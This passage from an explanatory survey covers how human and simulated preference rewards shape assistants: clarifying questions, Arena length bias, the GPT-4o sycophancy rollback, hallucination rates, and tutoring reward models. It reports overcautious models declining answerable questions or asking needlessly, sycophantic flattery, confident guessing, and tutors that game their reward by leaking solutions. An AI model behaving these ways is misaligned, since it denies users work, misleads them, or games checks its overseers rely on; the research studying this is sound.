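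Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to let the conversation continue before anyone judges the first reply. They designed the method for human raters but tested it with simulated ones, using trivia questions for which several people had supplied answers. It works as follows:

1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each accepted answer, a simulated user who wants that answer replies to every clarifying question.
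3. The model uses each reply to answer again.
4. A clarifying question scores the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share it satisfies immediately.
5. The higher score decides which reply is preferred, and a tie goes to the direct answer.

If ten people ask about Annie, the direct answer scores 5 out of 10 and the clarifying question scores 10. The question is better only if the model can use the reply. If the model found the right actress only half the time after hearing which version each person meant, the question would also score 5, and the direct answer would win the tie. Apart from this tie rule, the scoring does not penalise the extra turn, so a question that helped one more user in a hundred would win, even though all hundred would have to respond.

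The table shows F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answers and the accepted ones, out of 100.

| Training | Model turns | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised fine-tuning only | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, judged on the second turn | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
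| Asks or answers, judged on the second turn | About 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging the second turn produced better questions than an ordinary reward model did, by 4.4 to 5.6 points. This supports the claim that single-turn preferences can't identify a good question. But both methods ranked only clarifying questions in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether single-turn preferences favour direct answers over questions.

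Some of the gain from asking clarifying questions may come from the simulated users, who know the answer they want and can hint at it in ways that a real user who doesn't know the answer cannot. Even on unambiguous questions, which should need no clarification, Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 with direct answers to 38.3 with clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer itself, but weaker clues could have remained.

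Choosing when to ask was harder. The Llama 2 model that could either ask a clarifying question or answer directly asked 56% of the time. Its decisions matched human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It was better at predicting when a direct answer would succeed, at 61.9% compared with 55.4% for random choices.

### Rewards for a whole conversation

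Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead. For each candidate reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average, over several such continuations, of

task success − token penalty + interactivity

The token penalty grows with the length of the conversation, up to a maximum of 1, and another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

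One of their examples shows the single-turn problem in reward scores. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another reply first asked about such choices. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. A measure of task success gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the other reply contained none. When the scoring looked two or three turns ahead, the reply that asked first scored clearly higher.

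Training Llama 3.1 8B on this reward raised its accuracy on simulated maths conversations to 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the original model when it was only prompted to ask questions. The conversations also became shorter. The model's interactivity scores rose much more, but this is weaker evidence because interactivity was part of the reward.

The trained model also asked more questions on an unfamiliar test, where some of the requests were ambiguous and others were clear:

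| Model | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |

It asked questions about three times as often as the original model in both columns, so a large part of the change was a general increase in how often it asked.

In a study of 201 online workers who wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Users of a version that was only prompted to ask questions took about 6% longer than users of the original, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". However, everyone had to complete at least eight turns, which suits an assistant that asks questions, so the study gives little evidence about people who want a quick draft.

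*STaR-GATE* trains a model on its own most useful questions. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a task and a description of an invented user, and had it write an ideal personalised answer. Mistral 7B, which was not given the description, held ten conversations with a simulated version of that user. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable, then fine-tuned the model on its questions and its own final answer. After two rounds, GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original's on 72% of tasks.

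Most of that gain seems to have come from using the information better. When the original model wrote the final answers from the trained model's conversations, the win rate peaked at 57%. When Andukuri and colleagues trained on the questions without the answers, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. A later method, *TO-GATE* (2025), adds a penalty for ineffective questions.

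Good clarifying questions are of little use if a model doesn't know when to ask them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the two skills separately. The reward for a good question is the increase in the log-probability that a fixed model assigns to the correct answer after seeing the user's reply. If a reply raised that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward would be ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. A vague question that left it at 0.5 would receive no reward. A second reward, given at the end, depends on whether the request was ambiguous.

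The balance between such rewards matters. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained models to decline unanswerable questions and say what was missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model became much too cautious and its accuracy dropped sharply. A multi-turn reward can therefore lead a model to ask too many questions as easily as a single-turn reward can lead it to ask too few.

### Whether assistants ask when they should

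Ambiguity is common, at least in test questions. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) classifies between 16% and just over 50% of the questions in several benchmarks as underspecified. Benchmarks that accept only one answer give a clarifying question no more credit than "I don't know".

Su and Cardie tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 trivia questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked to answer, they nearly always did, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of ambiguous cases. Su and Cardie attribute this to rewards that favour answers over admissions of uncertainty, but they didn't test that explanation. Their prompt also asked for an answer, so the models may have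 left ambiguity unmentioned partly because they were following instructions.

Newer models sometimes ask for too much clarification and sometimes for too little. *LHAW* (2026) gives agents long tasks with missing details and a way to ask a simulated user about them. Among trials in which the agent asked something, a language model judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for needless clarification in 38%, and that Gemini models had asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, the share with too little clarification rose from 26% to 48% when the task failed. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, but these results don't fit the simple explanation that training makes assistants unwilling to ask.

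### Answering first

An assistant doesn't have to choose between guessing silently and asking. It can name the 1982 actress, say which version it assumed, and let the user correct it. Suppose the right answer is worth 1 to a user, replying to a clarifying question costs c, and reading a wrong answer and correcting it costs d. If half of users mean the 1982 version, the average values are

silent guess: 0.5

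question: 1 − c

stated assumption: 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − d) = 1 − 0.5d

Answering with a stated assumption is better than asking a clarifying question unless correcting a wrong assumption is more than twice as much trouble as replying to the question. For a trivia question, the two are about equal, so answering first is better. Here the assistant could also name all three actresses in one sentence, though a habit of covering every interpretation makes answers longer. When a wrong assumption would waste a ten-page report or an hour of an agent's work, correcting it is much more trouble, so asking first makes sense.

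A rater who prefers an immediate answer is sometimes right. Many people want something to react to, and they can't answer some clarifying questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software tasks, argues that a good question must be both relevant to the task and answerable by a typical user. Shaikh and colleagues add that frequent questions can lead people to disclose private information. A model harms users most when it guesses what they mean without telling them, and a rater who reads the prompt the same way as the model has no reason to notice the guess.

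### Hints as a separate case

Raters penalise refusals heavily, but there is much less evidence on whether they penalise hints or partial answers for being incomplete. None of the studies above gave raters both a full solution and a hint of similar length and quality. A good test would do this, and would also tell some raters that the student wants to learn and show others what the student writes next.

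Results for clarifying questions may not carry over to hints, because a hint about 3x + 5 = 20 doesn't get the assistant any information it needs. A reward that covers later turns therefore doesn't necessarily favour the hint. Under a reward like CollabLLM's, the worked solution achieves full task success in one turn, while the hint takes more turns and tokens to reach the same value of x. The hint would score higher overall only if its interactivity score made up the difference. To credit the hint for what it teaches, the reward would have to measure what the student can do afterwards, as some rewards for tutoring models try to do.

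## Evidence from deployed assistants

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT or Gemini with one thing changed and the rest held fixed, so the evidence about released assistants comes mostly from votes, benchmark scores and companies' explanations of their own mistakes. This evidence is closer to what users experience than training experiments are, but it rarely isolates a cause.

### Length in the Arena votes

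Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until early 2026. It ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, but gives each model one strength instead of giving each answer a score. In August 2024 the group that ran the site added the style of the answers to this calculation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which in simplified form is

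log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference

For length, the style difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled so that different features are comparable. Dividing by the total means that 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 520 and 500 (0.02). The other features are the numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases, and each has its own γ:

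| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival wins about 56% of votes when the two models are equally strong. That is close to the 55% in the earlier worked example, where training at k = 5 made the average answer a quarter longer. A one-unit advantage in lists wins only 50.8%. Leaving length out of the calculation more than triples the coefficient for lists, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

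The calculation accounts for each model's overall strength, so the length coefficient of 0.249 doesn't simply reflect better models writing longer answers. It depends on how people vote when a model writes more than usual compared with its rival. LMSYS acknowledges that the model may also be explaining its reasoning and getting the problem right on those occasions, so the coefficient may overstate how much voters like length for its own sake.

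Adjusting for style changed some rankings considerably:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini's fall looks dramatic partly because the models' scores were so close. At least five shared sixth place, so a small change in score could move a model many places. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and on hard prompts it rose only from fourth to third.

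The preference for length seems to have lasted. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues repeated the calculation in April 2025 with emoji and tone added, and got a length coefficient of 0.238. Before any adjustment for style, very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the style coefficients as fairly stable in votes up to July 2025. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects when models searched the web, so in August 2025 the site stopped adjusting the search ranking for style by default.

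None of these features measures hedging or clarifying questions. The votes are also a poor measure of how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. Voters can continue the conversation before choosing, but LMArena classed only 17.8% of prompts in the 2025 data as multi-turn, so most voters never saw what a question or a hint would have led to.

### A model customised for voters

The votes show what people prefer, but not whether a model learned its style from such preferences. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, provides more direct evidence. The version on the Arena differed from the one people could download. The site's operators called the Arena version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operators released more than 2,000 of its head-to-head results and added the downloadable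 version to the site.

Chen and colleagues describe the customised version and Grok-3 as models known for strong stylistic and emotional appeal. Both fell in the ranking after adjustment for length, formatting, emoji and tone, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Emoji probably contributed little to these changes, since their coefficient across all votes was close to zero (−0.004).

Here a developer aimed at human preference and produced a model whose rank depended partly on style. But "customized" could mean preference training, different instructions or a choice among several variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates how developers tested models privately on the Arena and reported only selected scores. This practice resembles best-of-N sampling, with whole models in place of answers. If a company tries ten equally capable variants and voters slightly favour length, the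 highest-scoring variant will tend to be wordy, even if length had no effect on the scores from any reward model involved.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail what went wrong.

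OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

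An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.4 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.6 higher. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.1 lower overall. At 50% it scores 0.1 higher, so training starts to favour it even though neither signal has changed. Under the theory of amplified agreement described earlier, optimisation then enlarges the effect.

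OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the trial's measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they captured much the same immediate reactions as the new reward signal. The trial was therefore a poor check on whether those reactions were misleading. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

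Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when user metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to run an optional trial phase before launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed a focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

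OpenAI's explanation is better evidence about cause than a ranking, because OpenAI knew what it had changed. But it called the explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes. Measuring the effect of the thumbs data would require comparing the update with a version trained the same way without that data.

The episode is evidence about length and confidence only by analogy, because OpenAI's account covers flattery, not whether answers became longer or more confident. The analogy is stronger for confidence, because users, like raters, often judge an answer before they could discover that a confident claim is false, so their feedback may reward such claims. It is weaker for length, because OpenAI's main reward signal had limited flattery but may not limit long answers.

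### Guessing and declining

Overconfidence is easier to observe in current models, at least when they guess at facts they don't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The test reports a "hallucination rate", which is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

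The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a guessing rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Google's models guessed far less. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on the launch of Gemini 4 Carbon, gives 11% for that model and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

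A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is often wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page with current results, gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, as a percentage of all questions. Fable must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. The table compares it with an invented model that is more cautious but knows less:

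| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Invented cautious model | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% | 48 |

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In the scheme of Kalai and colleagues, a one-point penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, at which Fable scores higher. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points, and the cautious model scores 32 to Fable's −29.

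Different measures of hallucination can also give very different results for the same model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI's hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2% and later 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 51%, but only among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

The rate can change quickly within one company. It fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The later rise to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret, because Artificial Analysis had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy. Reasoning effort may matter too. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% was measured at high effort, and the current results show 4% at medium effort. Perhaps a model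 that reasons for longer is more likely to come up with a candidate answer, which it then gives.

So a capable model does not have to guess half the time when it doesn't know the answer. But the spread from 4% to 59% does not show what causes the guessing. Google may have used different preference data, trained its models to abstain, or chosen benchmarks that penalise mistakes. Jackson and colleagues, like Kalai and colleagues, argue that benchmarks that reward guessing reinforce overconfidence in post-training, which can happen without human raters.

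The incentives have begun to change. AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main index, so a model can now rise in a prominent ranking by declining to guess. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's improvement partly to fewer hallucinations. Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the test first appeared. Better scores since then could come from greater knowledge as well as greater caution.

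The test is less informative about hedging because it has no separate category for a wrong answer that begins with "I think". A model could therefore learn to warn readers that it may be wrong without lowering its hallucination rate.

### Written rules in training

Developers also write down how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows that such rules are combined with human feedback in training, so they are not a separate correction for raters' mistakes. Agreement with the Model Spec is one of several considerations in the reward. OpenAI also said in its first statement that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback helps teach models how to apply the Model Spec's principles. If users reward long answers, their feedback could therefore influence what length a model learns to treat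 as suitable.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update, but the model was sycophantic anyway. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had no clear measure of how far the model had departed from the rule. Its testers do compare models with the Model Spec before launch, but the company describes this as partly a matter of judgement and taste. A rule about concise answers or honest uncertainty could fail in the same way.

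How much a rule affects training depends on its weight relative to the other signals, and neither OpenAI's account nor Anthropic's system card gives those weights. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3, discussed earlier, are more specific about how raters should treat length and uncertainty.

New releases don't always give fuller answers than their predecessors. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about software, and Artificial Analysis found that it was more likely to leave out key facts.

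## Reward models and training for tutoring

A tutor's best reply is often short, leaves the problem unsolved and gives the student more work. A rater who expects an answer could hold all of that against it. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, a benchmark for AI maths tutors, give the example of a student working out the cost of croissant sandwiches for 24 people. Each person gets two sandwiches, and mini croissants cost $8 for 12. The student correctly works out that this makes 48 sandwiches, but then allows two croissants per sandwich and arrives at $64 instead of $32. Here are four possible replies, with scores from a reward model that the researchers had trained to judge teaching:

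| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Praises the working and confirms $64 | −4.25 |
| Says that four dozen croissants are needed at $8 a dozen, and stops at "8*4 =" | −1.91 |
| Asks why the student multiplied 24 by 2 | 7.47 |
| Confirms the 48 sandwiches, then asks how many croissants each one requires | 7.66 |

The second reply came from a human teacher and takes the student closest to $32. The fourth gives less away, but it confirms the correct step and points to the mistake. The third scores almost as high. Macina and colleagues describe it as aimed at the exact error, although the step it questions, 24 × 2, is correct. In this example at least, the reward model's scores reflected whether a reply asked a probing question more than whether it asked the right one.

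### Expert and novice replies

Macina and colleagues tested reward models on teaching with 482 pairs of replies from Bridge, a dataset of real online lessons. In each pair, a novice tutor wrote one reply and an expert teacher wrote an improved version. The novices tended to give students the correct answer, while the experts used hints and questions. A reward model is right when it scores the expert's reply higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

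Two reward models with high scores on RewardBench, InternLM2 7B and a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B, did only slightly better than chance. Language models acting as judges stayed below 70%, even when told not to give high scores for revealing the full answer. A reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on teaching data, reached 84%.

A reward model that consistently preferred complete answers should have scored well below 50% on this test. The general reward models therefore seem to have missed what made the experts' replies better, which is a milder fault than consistently preferring the novices' replies. But the average could hide opposite preferences in different cases. A reward model might prefer the novice's reply when it gave the answer, and the expert's when the novice had written only "good try".

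Accuracy depended heavily on the training data. Training on over 22,000 synthetic pairs, each contrasting a guiding question with a step of the solution, gave an accuracy of only 60%. About 3,600 pairs from MathDial, in which human teachers talk to simulated students, gave 77%. About 4,500 pairs from MRBench gave 80%, and combining the MathDial and MRBench pairs gave the final 84%. MRBench is a set of tutoring dialogues with replies from people and language models, and annotators have marked each reply for eight qualities, such as whether it locates the mistake and whether it reveals the answer. Training on about 12,000 general chat preferences before MRBench left accuracy at 80%.

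### Solving problems and teaching them

Macina and colleagues then used their reward model to compare language models with human teachers. Each model had to continue a tutoring conversation in at most two sentences, so it could not gain an advantage by writing more. The win rate is the share of the model's replies that scored higher than the teacher's.

| Model | Problems solved | Win rate, simple prompt | Win rate, detailed teaching instructions |
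|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 6% | 7% |
| SocraticLM | 73% | 39% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 63% |

LearnLM, Google's version of Gemini for education, was the best at solving problems. With the simple prompt, it shared the highest win rate with the small Llama model, which was the worst at solving them. Across all eight models tested, solving and teaching scores were almost uncorrelated (about −0.06), although Macina and colleagues describe the two skills as a trade-off.

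Better evidence of a trade-off comes from a single model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math on tutoring dialogues, which produced SocraticLM, raised its win rate from 6% to 39% but cut its accuracy on problems from 88% to 73%. In longer dialogues, the small Llama model's win rate fell from 64% to 45%, while LearnLM's stayed about the same.

GPT-4o mini improved most when prompted to nudge the student and ask one question at a time. It could evidently produce hints but didn't do so by default.

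### What people value in a tutor's reply

Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, asked four people to choose between tutor replies from MRBench. After a first round, the annotators discussed their choices and agreed on an order of importance:

1. The reply is factually correct and relevant, and doesn't contradict what the student got right.
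2. It identifies and locates the mistake.
3. It guides the student step by step and makes the next step clear.
4. It addresses the student's main misunderstanding.
5. It doesn't reveal the final answer.
6. It is clear and coherent.

Withholding the answer ranks only fifth, and the annotators preferred a reply that gives the solution when hints have already failed. The exact order may not be reliable, since it came from a discussion rather than a statistical analysis of the choices.

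In one dialogue, the tutor asked for 6 times 9 + 2 and the student answered 99. One reply explained that multiplication comes before addition and told the student to try again. The other was "Great try! What was your first step?" A weighted sum of MRBench's marks put the explanation well ahead, at 4.55 to 3.30, because the question didn't locate the mistake. The human annotators preferred the question, with good reason. Adding first would give 66, not 99, so the explanation corrected a mistake that doesn't account for the student's answer. The question would help the tutor find the real mistake.

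Petukhova and Kochmar then trained small reward models on MRBench's marks and on edited replies that differed mainly in one quality. They tested them on 414 pairs with human preferences:

| Reward model | Agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|
| Petukhova and Kochmar's best, 0.5 billion parameters | 74% |
| MathTutorBench's, 1.5 billion | 69% |
| RewardAnything, 8 billion, with a written description of good tutoring | 68% |
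| Skywork V2, 8 billion | 64% |

The lead is probably smaller than it looks. The 74% is the best result from several mixtures of training data, some of which scored as low as 67%, and the researchers chose the best mixture using the same test. When they trained two larger base models on the two best mixtures, agreement was only 68% to 70%.

They also object that the Bridge test is too easy, because novices often wrote stock phrases such as "try again" or "check your answer". On 181 Bridge pairs, their reward model and MathTutorBench's both scored 83%. On the human preferences, MathTutorBench's model scored only 69%, even though its training data may have included some of those replies. The 84% reported earlier therefore overstates how well MathTutorBench's model can choose between two reasonable tutoring replies.

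The annotators had degrees in language processing or computer science and were not teachers. Petukhova and Kochmar acknowledge that teachers or students might rank the qualities differently. Still, the study shows that people can prefer the less complete reply when they know they are judging a tutor, which the general preference studies couldn't show.

### Training on teaching preferences

Developers can use preferences of this kind to train the tutor itself. *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models* (Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this without human raters. GPT-4 played both student and tutor in conversations about biology. On each turn, the tutor recorded its evaluation of the student's answer, the teaching action it had chosen and its progress through the problem. A smaller model, fine-tuned on similar conversations, replied to the same student. When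 its records differed from GPT-4's, the two turns formed a preference pair, with GPT-4's as the chosen answer and the smaller model's as the rejected one.

DPO on these pairs raised agreement with GPT-4's records from 64% to 77% for a Llama model and from 65% to 74% for a Mistral model. The improvement lasted through eight rounds of conversation, while the Llama model without DPO fell from 75% agreement to 60%. These figures measure how well the models imitate GPT-4's teaching decisions, which may not be the best.

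*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) reports that Google used RLHF to make LearnLM better at following teaching instructions over several turns. This changes the rater's task, because if the instructions tell the tutor not to give the answer, raters can prefer a hint for following them, even if they don't generally prefer hints.

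Petukhova and colleagues built their own preference pairs by having GPT-5 write a good reply to a student's mistake and GPT-4.1 worsen one aspect of it, for example by revealing the answer. They used supervised fine-tuning and then DPO to train Qwen3-8B on about 29,000 such pairs. Ten annotators preferred the trained model to GPT-5 in 54.3% of comparisons, which is close to a tie given that the test covered only 35 dialogues. When they didn't choose GPT-5, their most common reasons were that it had revealed the final answer and that it had given weaker guidance.

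GPT-5 rated 70.1% of the trained model's replies as factually correct, compared with 96.2% of its own. It also judged that 76% of its own factually correct replies gave the student a clear next step, whereas a small model trained to evaluate tutors put the figure at 20%. The researchers read the replies and found that many gave away the whole solution. A language model that labels preferences in place of human raters could therefore introduce its own bias towards completeness.

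### Rewarding the student's later success

Instead of judging replies, a developer can reward what happens after them. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had a tutor model talk to a simulated student, played by a Llama model, about a maths problem. The student then attempted the problem several times, and language models judged whether the tutor had given the answer away and whether its help was appropriate. The reward for the whole conversation is

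share of correct attempts − λ if any judge rejects the teaching

Suppose one tutor states the solution, and the student then gets all eight attempts right. Another tutor gives hints, and the student gets five of eight right. The judges accept only the second conversation.

| Penalty, λ | Reward for stating the solution | Reward for hints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
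| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 1.5 | −0.500 | 0.625 |

Hints get a higher reward once λ exceeds 0.375, the difference between the two success rates. If λ is above 1, any conversation the judges accept gets a higher reward than any they reject, even if the student in the accepted conversation then gets every attempt wrong.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several penalties and tested it on 500 new problems. The first column of results shows how much the simulated student's success rate rose after the conversation.

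| Tutor | Rise in success, in points | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the share of conversations that gave away the solution. The reward contained no human preferences, so a test that the student could pass by copying was enough to train the model to give away answers. Tutors trained with low penalties also used subtler shortcuts, such as reducing the problem to "2+3=?" and leaving the student only the sum. The share of leaks was higher at λ = 1 than at 0.75, so small differences between settings may be variation between runs.

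LearnLM hardly ever gave the solution away, but the simulated student was barely more successful with its help. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM withholds too much. The result could also be due to the simulated student, a Llama model, since nobody knows whether a hint that fails to help it would also fail to help a person.

A better test would use a new problem, so that the student had to apply the method and couldn't copy the answer. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) concludes that whether a reward for learning favours teaching over telling depends on how developers measure learning. With suitable measurements, its method produced a 27-billion-parameter tutor whose replies a reward model rated above human teachers' replies from MathDial more often than those of any other tutor tested. A language model again played the student. The reward also didn't credit the tutor for encouraging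 students or building rapport with them.

An explicit penalty may not always be necessary. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) describes a reward with two positive terms and a deduction that appears to be for direct answers, and reports that the deduction worked best with a weight of zero. One positive term already compares the level of thinking in the tutor's reply with that in the student's question, on a scale from remembering to creating. Going from level 1 to level 4 earns 0.6, so confirming a fact earns little. The other term rewards surface cues such as rhetorical questions and analogies, which a tutor could learn to overuse.

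### Several teaching goals in one reward

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the reward into eight goals, including accuracy, not giving the answer away too early, manageable explanations, guiding questions and emotional support. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, adding one component at a time. They scored the results out of 100 using their own reward model.

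| Training | Withholding the answer | Average of all eight goals | Rounds of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.9 | 81.5 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 74.1 | 88.6 | 16.7 |
| Each goal scaled separately | 84.7 | 91.0 | 16.4 |
| Scores rounded to five grades | 84.7 | 92.1 | 15.0 |
| Penalty for extra turns | 89.3 | 92.9 | 6.9 |

In the first round of reinforcement learning, the model's score for withholding answers fell slightly, while the average score across all goals rose. Chang and colleagues argue that when training averages the goals, those with widely varying scores can dominate the update. Scaling each goal's scores by their own variation gave withholding more influence.

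Reinforcement learning also more than doubled the length of the conversations. A tutor that gives hints can keep each reply short and still take 17 rounds. The penalty for extra turns lowers a score only within its grade. A conversation graded 0.7 on a goal can't fall below 0.6, the bottom of that grade. If it has ten more turns than the shortest completed conversation in its group, its score becomes 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.68. This is still above the next grade down, 0.5, so a tutor can't raise its score on a goal by accepting a lower grade to finish sooner.

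Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the finished tutor 76.5 for withholding, up from 41.1 for the original Qwen model. Experienced teachers compared complete dialogues without knowing which model had produced them, and preferred PEARL's to the original model's in 66% of cases, counting ties as half. But they preferred GPT-5.1 to PEARL, although GPT-5.1 gave more away, scoring only 51.6 for withholding.

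Teachers also compared 300 pairs of dialogues to test reward models. PEARL's reward model matched the teachers' choices 82.0% of the time, while MathTutorBench's matched them only 50.7% of the time. MathTutorBench trained its reward model on single replies, so the ability to judge a reply does not seem to carry over to a whole lesson. GPT-5.1 matched the teachers' choices 78.3% of the time, which suggests that recent general models can judge teaching much better than those in the 2025 benchmark.

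A good tutor also tells students when they are wrong, and models that ask good questions can still fail to do this. *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored models from 0 to 1 on whether they told students clearly that an answer was right or wrong. GPT-4.1 asked some of the most demanding questions, but scored only 0.43 when the student was wrong, compared with 0.87 when the student was right. A version of SocraticLM, which was trained to teach by asking questions, scored 0.14 on wrong answers, while the model it was built from scored 0.41. The training may have made it worse at pointing out mistakes.

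### Study modes and enforced limits

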